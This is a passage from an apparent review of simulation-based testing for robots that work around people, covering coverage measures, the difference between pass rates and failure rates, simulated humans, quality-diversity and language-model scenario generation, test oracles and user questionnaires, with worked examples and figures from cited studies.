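The campaign took about seven hours on a rented cluster with up to 1,920 processors. The robot covered 1,873 kilometres in 1,800 simulated hours, and the results filled 737 gigabytes. Pasch and colleagues don't report what the campaign cost or how much time people spent preparing it. For many developers, preparation is the bigger obstacle. One of the 14 experts interviewed for *Composable and executable scenarios for simulation-based testing of mobile robots* (2024) said that creating a simulation usually "required too much effort" for its long-term benefit.

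The robot passed 98 per cent of performance runs, 83 per cent of robustness runs and 61 per cent of safety runs. Repeating each scenario showed whether the robot failed it every time or only sometimes. In the safety tests, 94 per cent of failed runs came from scenarios that the robot failed every time, usually ones with many obstacles or an obstacle that appeared suddenly. In the robustness tests, where the sensors were unreliable, only 33 per cent of failed runs came from such consistently failed scenarios. A single run of each scenario would have found most of the safety problems but could easily have missed many of the robustness problems. Failures were concentrated at corners, at doorways and near walls.

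The 61 per cent figure needs care because the reported passes and failures add up to only 25,966, whereas twenty runs of each of the 1,872 safety scenarios should give 37,440 results. Pasch and colleagues excluded runs in which the robot failed to start, but they don't say whether this accounts for the whole difference.

The safety criterion was also strict. It treated each obstacle as a circle reaching the corners of the cube, so a robot that passed 20 centimetres from the flat side of a large cube counted as unsafe. That may be a sensible margin around people, but in many of the "safety failures" the robot could have narrowly missed the obstacle or even passed it normally.

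All the obstacles were cubes. Some appeared one or two metres ahead of the robot, roughly as a resident stepping out of a doorway would, but a cube doesn't keep walking or move aside. Developers would have to add a simulated person to run the corridor encounter.

### What coverage leaves out

*Coverage* is the share of the items on a defined list that the tests have exercised. Pasch and colleagues, for example, define it as the number of concrete scenarios run divided by the number of valid scenarios. The value of a coverage figure therefore depends on which items are on the list.

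*Code coverage* measures how much of the robot's program the tests have run, for instance by counting the statements that have run at least once. *Requirements coverage* counts how many written requirements have been tested. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) argue in *Situation coverage* that both can miss things the robot will meet in the world. For example, if the robot's software distinguishes only dry, wet and icy weather, tests can run all the code for those three conditions without revealing that the robot has no sensible plan for snow. Requirements coverage will also miss this if nobody wrote a requirement about snow.

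One proposed approach, *situation coverage*, uses a list of external situations. In one example, a self-driving car meets four types of road user (a car, a bicycle, a lorry and a pedestrian) at 15 shapes of junction, which gives 60 combinations to cover. For a nursing-home robot, developers could combine places, such as a corridor, a doorway and a lift, with people who walk unaided, use a walking frame or push a trolley.

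Alexander and colleagues recommend ticking off a combination of road user and junction only when the robot has interacted with that road user at that junction. Otherwise, testers might tick off a lorry at a junction when the robot car and the lorry were on the same map but never met. Even if they do meet, the test may be too easy. A lorry's back wheels swing out as it turns, but this endangers the car only if the two arrive from particular directions at the wrong moment. Testers could therefore tick off all 60 combinations without running the dangerous case.

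Situation coverage is also not yet clearly better than random test generation at finding faults. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) compared the two methods on a simulated car with planted faults. They performed similarly, with situation coverage very slightly ahead. The main benefit of situation coverage may be that it shows developers which listed situations they haven't tested.

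None of these measures can show what is missing from its own list. All 7,776 corridor runs would cover 100 per cent of the chosen values, but none would include a resident who feels dizzy and grabs the robot for support. The nursing-home therapist who described residents doing this would notice the omission at once.

Developers are less likely to omit scenarios if they draw them from sources other than the robot's specification. If the same mistaken assumption shapes both the program and its tests, the tests will miss the resulting fault. Lesage and Alexander base their simulated tests of a collaborative factory robot on its safety analysis. Developers could also use interviews, observation and accident reports.

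### Why a pass rate is not a failure rate

Testers who weight every combination equally learn how the robot performs across their list, not how often it will fail in use. Suppose the delivery robot fails whenever the corridor is 1.6 metres wide and the resident walks at 0.4 metres per second, and succeeds otherwise. It then fails in 216 of the 7,776 runs, or 2.8 per cent, however common those conditions are in use.

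In an old nursing home, half of all encounters might happen in corridors that narrow, and 40 per cent of residents might walk that slowly. If the two are unrelated, the robot will fail in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent of encounters. In an office where nobody walks that slowly, it will never fail in this way. To estimate the failure rate in use, testers must weight each situation by how often it occurs:

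failure rate in use = Σ (share of encounters in situation *i* × failure rate in situation *i*)

Σ means adding up the results for all the situations. The same applies to RoboVAST's safety tests. Adding more scenarios with empty corridors would probably have raised the 61 per cent without any change to the robot.

Equal weighting is still useful for finding failures, because rare situations get as many runs as common ones. Testers can weight the results afterwards if they know how often each situation occurs at the site. But Alexander and colleagues warn that such estimates will always be at least slightly wrong, so testers need a wide margin before they dismiss a situation as too rare to matter. They suggest that if the safety target is one in a million, testers might dismiss only situations they estimate at one in a hundred million.

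### Shared scenarios and local ones

If each research group invents its own scenarios, nobody can tell whether a better result comes from a better robot or an easier test. Shared benchmarks avoid this problem and make it harder for developers to choose scenarios that favor their robot. They also let developers check that a software update hasn't made anything worse. Francis and colleagues point out that shared benchmarks have sped up progress in computer vision and language processing. They add that few existing benchmarks for robots operating around people cover unusual cases well, and that those easiest to run on a large scale tend not to base their evaluations on human data.

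However, a benchmark cannot represent every place, and good behaviour in one place may be wrong in another. Francis and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, where arriving matters more than being polite. A robot carrying laundry down the same corridor should probably wait for people to pass. Local people also know about situations that no benchmark includes, such as residents gathering outside the dining room before lunch.

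Recreating a site takes work, and developers often simplify it. Two-thirds of the experts interviewed for *Composable and executable scenarios* had tried to copy a real environment in simulation, but the result was mostly a set of walls, sometimes with furniture. That may be enough to test whether a robot can find its way. In the corridor encounter, however, whether the robot has room to move aside could depend on the handrails, parked wheelchairs and half-open doors that such a model leaves out.

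Developers can use a common benchmark to rule out weak controllers and then test the remaining ones in scenarios from the site where the robot will work. For example, a home with wide, open rooms might reasonably choose the cautious controller that people rated highest in RESONATE's mixed scenario, but a home with a tight corner beside the lift should first check whether the controller still gets stuck there.

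## Simulated people and automated search for failures

Much of what a robot's program must handle comes from the people around it, and what they do depends partly on what the robot has just done. Testers therefore run the program in a simulated world that contains simulated people. The testers decide what these people do, and the simulator works out what the robot's sensors would detect. A list of invented sensor readings can't capture this interaction, because the readings might show someone pulling on an object while their hand is a metre away, and they would stay the same if the robot did something unexpected.

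### A testbench for handing over objects

*Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) describes tests of the code that controls BERT2, a humanoid torso with two arms that hands objects to people. A person asks for an object by voice, the robot picks it up and holds it out, and the person says they are ready. The robot then checks whether the person is pulling on the object, has a hand close to it and is looking at it. It should let go only if all three checks succeed. The person may also give up halfway, and the robot may run out of time.

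The researchers borrowed *coverage-driven verification* from microchip design, where a record of what the tests have exercised guides the choice of further tests. Their testbench has four parts:

1. The *test generator* writes a script for the simulated person and surroundings. It begins with a sequence of actions, such as asking for the object, waiting and looking at it. It then fills in exact values, such as a wait of two seconds or a head position within a set range.
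2. The *driver* sends each action to the part of the simulator that performs it, and waits for the robot where the script depends on its response.
3. The *checker* uses assertion monitors, small programs that report whether each requirement held during the run.
4. The *coverage collector* records which requirements, lines of code and combinations of human and robot actions the tests have exercised.

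The team compared three ways of writing the scripts. Random scripts put actions in any order, as if the person were ignoring the procedure. Constrained scripts were also random, except that the person always activated the robot. For model-based scripts, the team built a mathematical model of a person and robot following the procedure. They then used a model checker to find a path to a particular outcome, such as the robot letting go, and took the person's actions along that path as the script.

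| | 100 random runs | 100 constrained runs | 4 model-based runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three checks succeeded, so the robot should let go | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Robot hit the person | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot closed its hand when the person was too close | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot's hand exceeded 250 mm per second | 100 | 100 | 4 |

Four model-based runs checked every requirement and produced a collision that 200 other runs had missed. Random scripts rarely get through a procedure in which several things must happen in the right order. Any run would have exposed the speeding, but only the random runs revealed that the robot could close its gripper on the person's hand. In the model, people follow the procedure, so they have little reason to put a hand in the gripper at the wrong moment, and there were only four model-based runs. Checking every requirement once therefore does not replace trying many kinds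 of behaviour, and the two approaches work best together.

### People with beliefs and goals

Building the mathematical model took a lot of work, and getting a path from it required formulas in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. In *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) tried to make this easier with *belief-desire-intention agents*. Such an agent is a program with statements it treats as true (beliefs), goals (desires) and plans it has adopted for reaching them (intentions). A new belief or goal triggers a matching plan.

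In this study, BERT2 handed a worker the four legs of a table, one at a time. One agent played the worker, another represented the robot's program, and a third controlled the test by giving the worker beliefs. For example, a belief that they need a second leg triggers the worker's plan to ask for it. The request gives the robot agent a belief that triggers its plan to pick up a leg. Another belief makes the worker bored, and they stop taking part. The test generator turns the resulting actions into a script and adds exact movements and timings, as in the earlier testbench.

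The beliefs allowed 32,768 different tests. The researchers selected 130 and turned them into 138 runs. In one run the robot took too long to release a leg, and in 12 it closed its hand while the person's hand was too near. The paper also counts all 138 runs as passing the hand-closing requirement, perhaps because each run could include several handovers. The robot kept to its speed limit every time, but the limit now applied to its joints (0.25 radians per second) rather than its hand. At that limit, a hand one metre from a single turning joint moves at 250 millimetres per second, and several joints turning together could move it faster.

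The comparison with random testing is less informative than it looks, because the researchers set up the 30 random runs so that the worker never asked for a leg. None of those runs checked three of the four requirements. The researchers also compared how much of the handover code the tests ran. Tests generated by agents and by model checking both ran a large share of it, far more than random tests did, although the figures for model checking and random testing came from the earlier study.

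The main argument for agents is therefore convenience. The researchers got a complete handover by setting four beliefs, without using temporal logic. A care worker could probably suggest useful beliefs too, for instance that a resident thinks the robot has finished when it hasn't. But agents only carry out plans that someone has programmed, so a simulated resident will lean on the robot only if a programmer has thought of it.

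### Searching for the worst failure of each kind

Testers can also use the result of each run to choose a next run that is more likely to expose a failure. A program that looks only for the worst result tends to return failures that are useless because they are obvious and unlikely to happen. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) gives the example of a user who constantly pushes a joystick in the wrong direction. A *quality-diversity search* instead collects the worst failure of each kind, so developers can see, for example, how clumsy a user can be before the robot stops helping.

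Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested a program that helps people steer a robot arm with a joystick. Two bottles stand on a table. The program predicts from the joystick input which bottle the user wants and adds its own movement towards that bottle. Each scenario consists of nine numbers: two coordinates for each bottle and five sideways errors of up to 5 centimetres each in the path that the simulated user tries to follow. The score is the time the arm takes to reach the right bottle, up to a limit of 10 seconds. The search looks for scenarios with high scores, which mean the robot performed worse.

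The search keeps its results in an archive, a grid with 25 rows for the distance between the bottles and 100 columns for how far the user strays from a straight path. It works like this:

1. Generate 100 random scenarios, simulate them and put each in the cell that matches its distance and straying. If two belong in the same cell, keep the one with the higher score.
2. Pick a stored scenario at random and alter its numbers slightly.
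3. Simulate the altered scenario, and work out its score and its cell.
4. If the cell is empty or holds a scenario with a lower score, store the new one there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to step 2 until there have been 10,000 simulations.

Suppose a stored scenario has the bottles 6 centimetres apart sideways and 8 centimetres apart in depth, and the user's errors are 1, −2, 2, 0 and 0 centimetres. Its two features are:

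distance = √(6² + 8²) = 10 cm

straying = √(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3 cm

The arm takes 6 seconds. The search then moves one bottle a centimetre closer in depth, which makes the distance √(6² + 7²) ≈ 9.2 centimetres. It also changes the errors to 1.2, −2.4, 2.4, 0 and 0, so the user strays by 3.6 centimetres. The rows are about 1.3 centimetres wide, and both distances fall in the same one. The columns are only about a millimetre wide, so the new scenario belongs several columns further along. The arm takes 8 seconds in the new scenario, so if the cell already holds a 7-second scenario, the new one replaces it. The 6-second scenario stays where it is, because it is still the worst one found for a user who strays by about 3 centimetres.

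Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared this method with random selection and with CMA-ES, a standard optimiser that searches for the single worst result. Each trial used 10,000 simulations and took about 20 minutes on a 64-core processor. The last column here is the total score divided by the number of filled cells.

| Method | Cells filled | Average time in filled cells |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 48% | 6.4 s |
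| Optimiser | 39% | 7.6 s |
| Quality-diversity search | 63% | 7.1 s |

The optimiser found severe failures but concentrated on a few kinds. Random selection had trouble filling the edges of the grid, because it produces an almost perfect user only when all five errors happen to be small, which is rare. When the researchers sorted scenarios by a measure of the user's rationality instead of straying, random selection filled 22 per cent of the cells and quality-diversity search filled 63 per cent.

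Predictably, the arm may go to the wrong bottle if the user steers badly and the bottles are close together. But it also failed with an almost perfect user when one bottle stood directly behind the other. The arm reached the front bottle on its way to the back one and stopped there. The program's cost function drops when the arm gets near an object, so the program inferred with high confidence that the user wanted the front bottle. Removing that drop fixed both failures. The researchers also reproduced some of the scenarios on a real arm with a real joystick.

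They then ran the search on a simpler program, which takes a weighted average of the user's command and the robot's. If the user steers to the left of an obstacle and the robot to the right, the averaged command can send the robot straight into it. Theorists had already predicted this problem, and the search produced concrete examples.

### Predicting results to save simulations

Ten thousand simulations are practical if each lasts a few seconds, but many shared tasks take minutes. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) therefore trained a neural network to predict the results. In their main task, a person labels three boxes while a robot arm stamps them. The two can't work on the same box at once, so the robot has to guess where the person is going and choose a different box.

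The network receives the positions of the boxes and predicts where the person and the arm will move, then uses those movements to predict the finishing time and the scenario's place in the archive. The search has two loops. The inner loop looks for bad scenarios using only the network's predictions. The outer loop repairs any layout with overlapping or unreachable boxes, runs a selection of scenarios in the simulator, stores the true results and retrains the network on them. If the search exploits a mistaken prediction, the simulation reveals the mistake and the network learns from it.

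After 10,000 simulations, the better of two versions of this method scored about 113,000 in total. The best search without a predictor reached 87,000, and random selection reached 62,000. When the researchers sorted scenarios by different features, the predictor no longer had a significant advantage over the 2020 method. Each search took 12 to 24 hours. On the joystick task, where a simulation lasts only seconds, training the network took more time than it saved.

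The network put only 2 to 4 per cent of scenarios in exactly the right cell, though most of its errors were fairly small. Its predictions are good enough for choosing what to simulate next, but developers shouldn't treat them as test results.

In another experiment, the search could also change how fast and how rationally the simulated person moved. The predictor's advantage then disappeared, with total scores of about 120,800 with it and 120,700 without it. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that changes in the person affect the outcome much more than changes in the boxes, and are therefore harder to predict. The predictor may therefore be of little help to anyone who mainly wants to test a robot with many kinds of people.

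### Scenarios written by language models

In these searches, a simulated person is little more than a path with errors in it, whereas a real warehouse worker has reasons for being in a particular place. In *Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1, a model that accepts images and text, to supply those reasons. They developed their tool, RVSG, with the Spanish company PAL Robotics and tried it on the company's TIAGo OMNI Base, a wheeled robot that moves goods.

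Testers give RVSG a requirement to violate, a simulated warehouse, the robot's route and a labelled map with a grid. The model describes what two workers are doing, gives each of them tasks and picks the grid points they will walk through. It then checks the plan and writes it in a form the simulator can run. Another program, HuNavSim, moves the workers and makes them react to the robot and each other. After each run, the model receives the positions and the score and revises the plan. After four revisions, it writes a new scenario, and it receives its earlier scenarios so that it can avoid repeating them. Ten scenarios with five versions each make 50 runs for each combination of route and requirement.

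The researchers compared RVSG with a version that had no feedback or memory. They had dropped ordinary random search after it did much worse in a pilot study. Across five routes, the robot's average distance from the nearest object was 1.95 to 3.72 metres with the reduced version and 0.39 to 1.50 metres with the full version. A short average distance can be safe, as when a worker walks beside the robot the whole way. But the robot also caused more collisions with people on every route under the full version, and the largest increase in the average count was from 0.7 to 8.

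RVSG was much less effective at delaying the robot. The journeys took 20 to 31 seconds without feedback and only 2 to 7 per cent longer with it, which is probably too small a delay to count as a failure in a warehouse. The full version's descriptions were always more varied, but the movements in the simulator were more varied in only seven of 15 comparisons, and in none of the five that targeted collisions. Evidently, different descriptions of the workers can lead to much the same encounter with the robot. Wu and colleagues report that unguided generation sometimes revealed rare cases that the guided search missed, and they suggest combining the two.

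People still have to check the model's description of the warehouse, and the researchers recommend also labelling the map by hand. The paper doesn't give the running time or the cost of the model calls, so a company would have to work out whether RVSG is cheaper than asking an experienced warehouse worker for ten awkward situations.

### Scenarios for training and scenarios for testing

Developers also generate scenarios to teach robots what to do. *GenPHRI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns an instruction such as "scratch a person's right forearm" into a simulated scene. The system creates a human body in a suitable posture, places it on furniture, positions the robot and writes the robot's movements. At each stage, one AI agent makes a proposal and another criticises it using images and measurements. A coordinating agent then decides whether to accept the result,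 try again or return to an earlier stage. All the agents use Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The system produced 50 scenarios without human intervention, including washing, massage and drying with a towel. This took 254.4 hours of graphics-processor time and 9,170 model calls, or about five hours and 183 calls per scenario. To find out what the agents contributed, the researchers tried a washing scenario on 100 simulated bodies. The robot could reach every planned point on all 100 bodies with the full system, on 57 without the coordinating agent, and on none without feedback.

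These results are good for training, which needs many examples of a task done properly. They would be a problem for testing, because testers need situations in which the robot might fail. For example, if the robot stands too far away to reach the person's arm, GenPHRI can move it closer. A tester would want to keep that scenario, because a busy carer may well leave the robot in the wrong place. RVSG is built to find situations in which the robot might fail, but a robot that learned only from them could become far too cautious.

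Using the same generator for training and testing can also hide the generator's errors. Wang and colleagues trained a robot on 1,000 simulated demonstrations for each of two tasks, which took about 20 hours per task on four graphics processors. They then tested it on 20 simulated bodies it had not encountered in training. This can show whether the robot copes with a new body shape. But the same generator produced the new bodies, so if all its simulated people are unrealistic in the same way, the robot can learn the error and still pass.

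The evidence about training is more encouraging. *NavIsaacLab* (2026) presents a crowd simulator and reports that robots trained in it could navigate in the real world without further adjustment. However, a simulated crowd that is realistic enough to teach a robot to move along a school corridor may still be too unrealistic to reveal most of the ways the robot could fail there.

### Whether simulated people behave like real ones

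Wang and colleagues also tried their trained robot on 12 real people aged 18 to 35. It washed their backs and legs with a towel and scratched their forearms. The table shows the average share of target spots it reached.

| Task | Simulated people | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Washing | 86% | 80% |
| Scratching, arm still | 92% | 79% |
| Scratching, arm moves once | 92% | 63% |

The two columns use different measures. In simulation, the tool only had to pass within 2 centimetres of a spot, while on a real person it had to touch a marker or wipe it off. This could explain some of the gap in every row, but it less easily explains why moving the arm made no difference in simulation and lowered performance by 16 percentage points with real people. The simulated arms moved by only 2 or 3 centimetres, whereas the participants chose how far to move. A developer who relied on the simulation would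 have concluded that movement hardly mattered.

Simulated pedestrians have similar limitations. *RANGER* (2026), which describes a method for training robots to navigate among people, acknowledges that its pedestrians do not fully account for their interactions with the robot. Real people and robots negotiate. One slows down, and the other notices and goes first. A simulated pedestrian who ignores the robot can make a test too hard, because a real person would have stepped aside, or too easy, because a real person might stop in surprise or step the same way as the robot. In Bhatt and colleagues' simulation, the person who labels boxes also ignores the robot when choosing where to go.

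Small changes in the simulated population can change which robot controller looks best. In *PopNavShift*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 600 fictional personal profiles to Gemini 3.7 Flash and asked how each person would react to a robot in eight situations. They used fixed formulas to turn the answers into settings for simulated pedestrians, such as walking speed, preferred distance from the robot and willingness to give way. They then ran three robot controllers through the same encounters with different groups of these pedestrians, for a total of 7,488 runs. They measured how long the robot took and how much it delayed each pedestrian compared with the same walk without a robot.

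They changed one fact in 202 of the profiles, giving a deadline to people who had been in little or no hurry. When they compared the controllers in pairs, the order reversed in 8.6 per cent of cases for the robot's travel time and in 22.4 per cent for the average delay to pedestrians. A hospital could therefore choose the controller that delays relaxed visitors least in a test, then find that another would have been better for visitors in a hurry.

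Tan and colleagues' results show that the choice of simulated people matters, but they don't show which choice is right, because the team did not fit the formulas to recordings of real pedestrians. A language model's description of how a hurried person walks might be quite good or badly wrong, and the size of the effect depends on that description.

Studies of text-based software have compared real people with language models playing people more directly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real ones on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave consistently more positive feedback, while real people made finer distinctions. More capable models were not always more realistic, so developers can't assume that the next model will solve the problem. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner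 and Chiou, 2026) compared 30 people with GPT-4o and found signs of bias and a lack of depth in the model's writing and judgements.

*LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. An AI agent had to collect information from several simulated colleagues, and in 100 examples the researchers replaced some of them with real people. The conversations were similar, and the results were slightly better with real people. The colleagues mainly had to pass on information from documents given to them, which leaves little room for personality. Simulated users seem more trustworthy for this kind of task than for judging whether something was pleasant or annoying.

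Applying these findings to robots requires some caution, because the text studies did not involve a machine moving towards anyone. But a bias towards positive feedback would be especially harmful in user validation, because simulated residents could approve a robot that real residents can't stand. Developers can reasonably use language models to suggest what people might do near a robot, but they should ask real people how they feel about it.

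### Possible failures and likely ones

A search can show that a failure is possible under the simulator's rules, but not how often it will happen. As with evenly spaced tests, the share of cells with failures is not a failure rate.

Sometimes a failure depends on the simulated person behaving in a way that no real person would. The robot arm stopped at the front bottle partly because of the program's confidence in the wrong bottle, and partly because the simulated user pushed the joystick more weakly as the arm approached the next point on the planned path. Close to such a point, the robot's own movement towards the wrong bottle cancelled out the user's command. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that a user who pushed as hard as possible would free the arm, and a real person would surely try that. The search recorded a complete failure, but a real user would have an annoying struggle with the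 robot, which is a different problem, though still worth fixing.

Searches select unrealistic simulated people because they reward bad results regardless of the cause. Suppose the score is the time needed to label and stamp three boxes, and the search can choose any walking speed for the person. It will soon find a person who barely moves, which makes every layout slow even if the robot does everything right. Bhatt and colleagues avoided this by limiting how slow and irrational the simulated person could be. Developers could also subtract the time that the best possible robot would have needed with the same person, so that the score measures only the delay the robot caused.

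If developers set limits on simulated people's behavior by intuition, they may exclude real people. A range of walking speeds that seems reasonable to a healthy engineer could leave out many nursing home residents. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) describes a failure in which the simulated person reaches for an object too fast for the robot to predict which one, so both go for the same one. Developers can check whether this is realistic by measuring how fast people reach.

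The search can also find failures caused by mistakes in the simulated robot. Bhatt and colleagues found that some of the failures they found came from bugs in their own software, such as one that kept the simulated arm from reaching positions the real arm could reach. They fixed the bugs and regard finding them as an unexpected benefit. Because of such bugs, someone has to examine each failure before blaming the robot.

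Repeating a failure on a real robot rules out some of these errors, but it does not show that the failure is likely. Bhatt and colleagues recreated four scenarios with a real arm and a person who copied the simulated person's movements. They state that this shows only that the failures will occur if users act that way. Because such failures are rare, they would need very many participants to see one happen spontaneously. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest an easier approach, which is to place the objects where the search found a failure, let people act freely and see whether they do what the simulated user did. This would show how often people's behaviour triggers the failure in that layout, although developers would still need to know how common the layout is.

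Rare failures still matter if the harm is severe, especially when many robots are in use. If a robot drops a hot drink on someone once in 10,000 handovers, a thousand robots that each make 20 handovers a day will do it twice a day on average. Developers may decide to prevent such an accident even if they can't estimate its probability, particularly if the remedy is cheap.

But the reply only works for failures that a real person could trigger, and only if the search targets severe harm. The archives described here ranked scenarios by time, so a slow but harmless handover would score higher than a quick one that crushed someone's fingers. To find dangerous failures, developers would have to score something like contact force or the speed at which the robot approaches a person's face.

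Preventing a rare failure can also make ordinary use worse. The drop in the cost function that trapped the arm at the front bottle can help users line up the gripper with the object they want. Removing it would prevent a failure that occurs only with an unusual arrangement of bottles, but might make every other grasp a little harder. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore suggest keeping the drop and making the distance at which it begins depend on how far apart the objects are.

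## Deciding whether the behaviour was acceptable

Every test involves a decision about what counts as bad behaviour, and the test oracle applies that decision. Developers who score runs by time, for example, have decided that slowness does. An assertion monitor checks a stated condition during the run. Testers can also compare physical measures, such as distance, speed and contact force, with a limit. Observers can rate a run live or from a recording, and users can report how they experienced it.

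These oracles can disagree about the same run. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (Pirk, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that briefly drove onto a person's foot when they met at a blind corner. An observer would hardly have noticed, but the person's answers immediately afterwards were clearly negative. A monitor that represented the person as a small circle on a map could also have missed the contact, because shoes can stick out beyond the circle.

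### A monitor that can report "not tested"

The imaginary restaurant robot that Chur and colleagues describe must wait in the kitchen until staff confirm that they have loaded the order correctly. A monitor for this requirement could look like this:

```
checks = 0
violations = 0

each time the robot leaves the pickup point to deliver an order:
    checks = checks + 1
    if staff have not confirmed that this order is loaded:
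        violations = violations + 1

at the end of the run:
    if violations > 0:    report "failed"
    else if checks = 0:   report "not tested"
    else:                 report "passed"
```

Suppose a chair blocks the kitchen door in all 50 simulated runs, so the robot never reaches the pickup point. A monitor that counted only violations would find none and report 50 passes. Those passes would be logically correct, because the requirement "if the robot leaves, staff have confirmed" is true whenever the robot doesn't leave, but the developers would not know whether the robot waits for confirmation. Three requirements went unchecked in much the same way in the random tests of the robot that handed over table legs.

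Even a run with several checks can mislead. If the simulated staff always confirm within five seconds, a robot that ignores them and drives off after ten will pass every time. At least one run needs staff who take a minute to confirm. The monitor also can't detect when staff confirm the wrong meal, so its check for "correctly loaded" shows only that somebody pressed the button.

### A permitted pass that feels threatening

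Suppose a robot may travel at up to 0.8 metres per second and must stay at least 0.4 metres from people. It meets a resident in a corridor, and both are moving at 0.6 metres per second. In one run the robot heads straight for her and turns aside when they are 2.4 metres apart. In another it turns aside at 6 metres. Both times it passes her at a distance of half a metre. The time left before a collision when the robot turns is:

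late turn: 2.4 ÷ (0.6 + 0.6) = 2 seconds

early turn: 6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.6) = 5 seconds

A monitor for speed and minimum distance passes both runs, but in the first the resident has several seconds to wonder whether the robot has detected her. Measuring time to collision or asking her would distinguish the runs. A record of her movements would also distinguish them if she stopped or stepped towards the wall.

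The RESONATE experiments, in which Trepella and colleagues compared eight controllers, include a real pair of results like this. Both controllers in the table stayed below 0.6 metres per second and passed a person in a hallway without colliding. One treated people as ordinary obstacles, and the other was also designed to avoid crowding them. Ratings are out of 5.

| Five passing runs with each controller | People as obstacles | Avoids crowding people |
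|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 5 | 5 |
| Average time to goal | 11.0 s | 11.6 s |
| Average distance to the person | 1.87 m | 1.88 m |
| Rating for safety | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Rating for anticipating the person's movements | 1.8 | 2.8 |

The low rating for anticipation suggests that the first robot reacted late, although the averages can't confirm this. An average distance over a whole run also doesn't show how close the robot came at its nearest point. The difference in safety ratings was not statistically significant. The safety rating covered near-collisions and intrusion into personal space but did not directly measure fear, so a low score does not necessarily mean someone felt threatened.

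Distance was still related to the safety rating. Across all eight controllers, the published averages for passing give a correlation of about 0.67 between the two, where 1 means they rise together perfectly and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. Trepella and colleagues also measured the share of time the robot spent in zones that the anthropologist Edward Hall defined for distances between people. His "intimate" zone ends at 0.45 metres and his "personal" zone at 1.2 metres. These zones describe people's habits with each other, and a resident might want more or less room from a machine.

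Distance is of little use as a measure when the task involves touch, as in dressing or washing a person. Testers can measure contact force instead, but a push well within the official limits can still alarm someone who did not expect it.

### Asking the person who was there

Pirk and colleagues designed their protocol so that other laboratories could repeat it cheaply. A person and a robot act out one of five encounters:

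- **Frontal approach:** they move towards each other, and the robot should make room early.
- **Intersection, robot waits:** their paths cross, and the robot should stop until the person has gone.
- **Intersection, person gestures:** both stop, the person waves the robot through, and it should go.
- **Narrow doorway:** whoever arrives second should wait.
- **Blind corner:** they meet suddenly, and the robot should yield or avoid the meeting altogether.

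The person receives brief instructions about where to walk, when to start and what the robot should do. Each run takes 15 to 45 seconds. The person then spends 20 to 40 seconds rating four or five of the 21 statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They can also answer 0 if they cannot tell or something went wrong.

Pirk and colleagues used the frontal approach to compare an ordinary controller with one that had learned from 300 expert demonstrations. Each made 20 runs, with these average ratings:

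| Statement | Ordinary controller | Trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| The robot moved to avoid me | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| The robot obstructed my path | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| It kept a safe and comfortable distance | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| It nearly collided with me | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| It was clear what it wanted to do | 2.6 | 4.3 |

Agreement with the second and fourth statements is bad, so the researchers reverse those ratings by subtracting them from 6. For the ordinary controller this gives:

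(2.3 + 1.7 + 2.0 + 2.1 + 2.6) ÷ 5 ≈ 2.1

The paper reports 2.2, probably because it averages unrounded ratings. It reports 4.3 for the trained controller. The questionnaire can clearly distinguish a considerate robot from an inconsiderate one. But the 300 demonstrations were also of frontal approaches, so the result is weak evidence of how the trained robot would behave at a doorway.

Averaging scores across runs can hide a serious failure, such as the run in which the robot drove onto someone's foot. The person strongly disagreed that the robot had moved to avoid them (1) and disagreed that it had stopped to let them pass (2). They were neutral about one of the two negative statements and strongly agreed with the other, which score 3 and 1 after reversal. The four scores average 1.75. If nine other runs scored 3.5 each, the average for all ten would be 3.3, and readers could not tell from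 it that the robot had touched anyone, so testers should report any contact separately.

Pirk and colleagues argue that the ratings are repeatable. Three participants gave the frontal approach overall scores of 2.5, 2.7 and 2.8, and one participant who did it 90 times, in three sets, gave 2.5, 2.4 and 2.6. However, similar overall scores can come from different answers. In those three sets, the average for the statement about near-collisions was 2.0, then 1.0, then 3.0, and changes in the other answers cancelled this out. The robot may have behaved differently each time, or the participant may have changed their idea of a near-collision, and the overall scores don't show which.

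The wording could also be improved, because a single statement covers both safety and comfort. A robot can keep a distance that is safe but uncomfortable, so a person who was frightened but unharmed would be unsure how to answer.

### Standard questionnaires

Pirk's statements fit particular encounters, but researchers who want to compare quite different robots often use general questionnaires about people's impressions. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) uses two of the best known. The *Godspeed* questionnaire has 24 items on five subjects: how humanlike, lively, likeable and intelligent the robot seems, and how safe people feel with it. For perceived safety, people rate their own state between opposites such as "anxious" and "relaxed". The *Robotic Social Attributes Scale* (RoSAS) has 18 items on warmth, competence and discomfort, and people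 rate how well words such as "scary" or "awkward" fit the robot.

The results can depend on which questionnaire researchers choose. In a trial by Lockwood and colleagues, four laboratory members talked to a humanoid robot. Their average score for perceived safety on Godspeed was 2.9 out of 5, which suggests some unease, but their average for discomfort on RoSAS was only 2.3 out of 9. With so few participants, the trial is weak evidence that the two questionnaires give different impressions.

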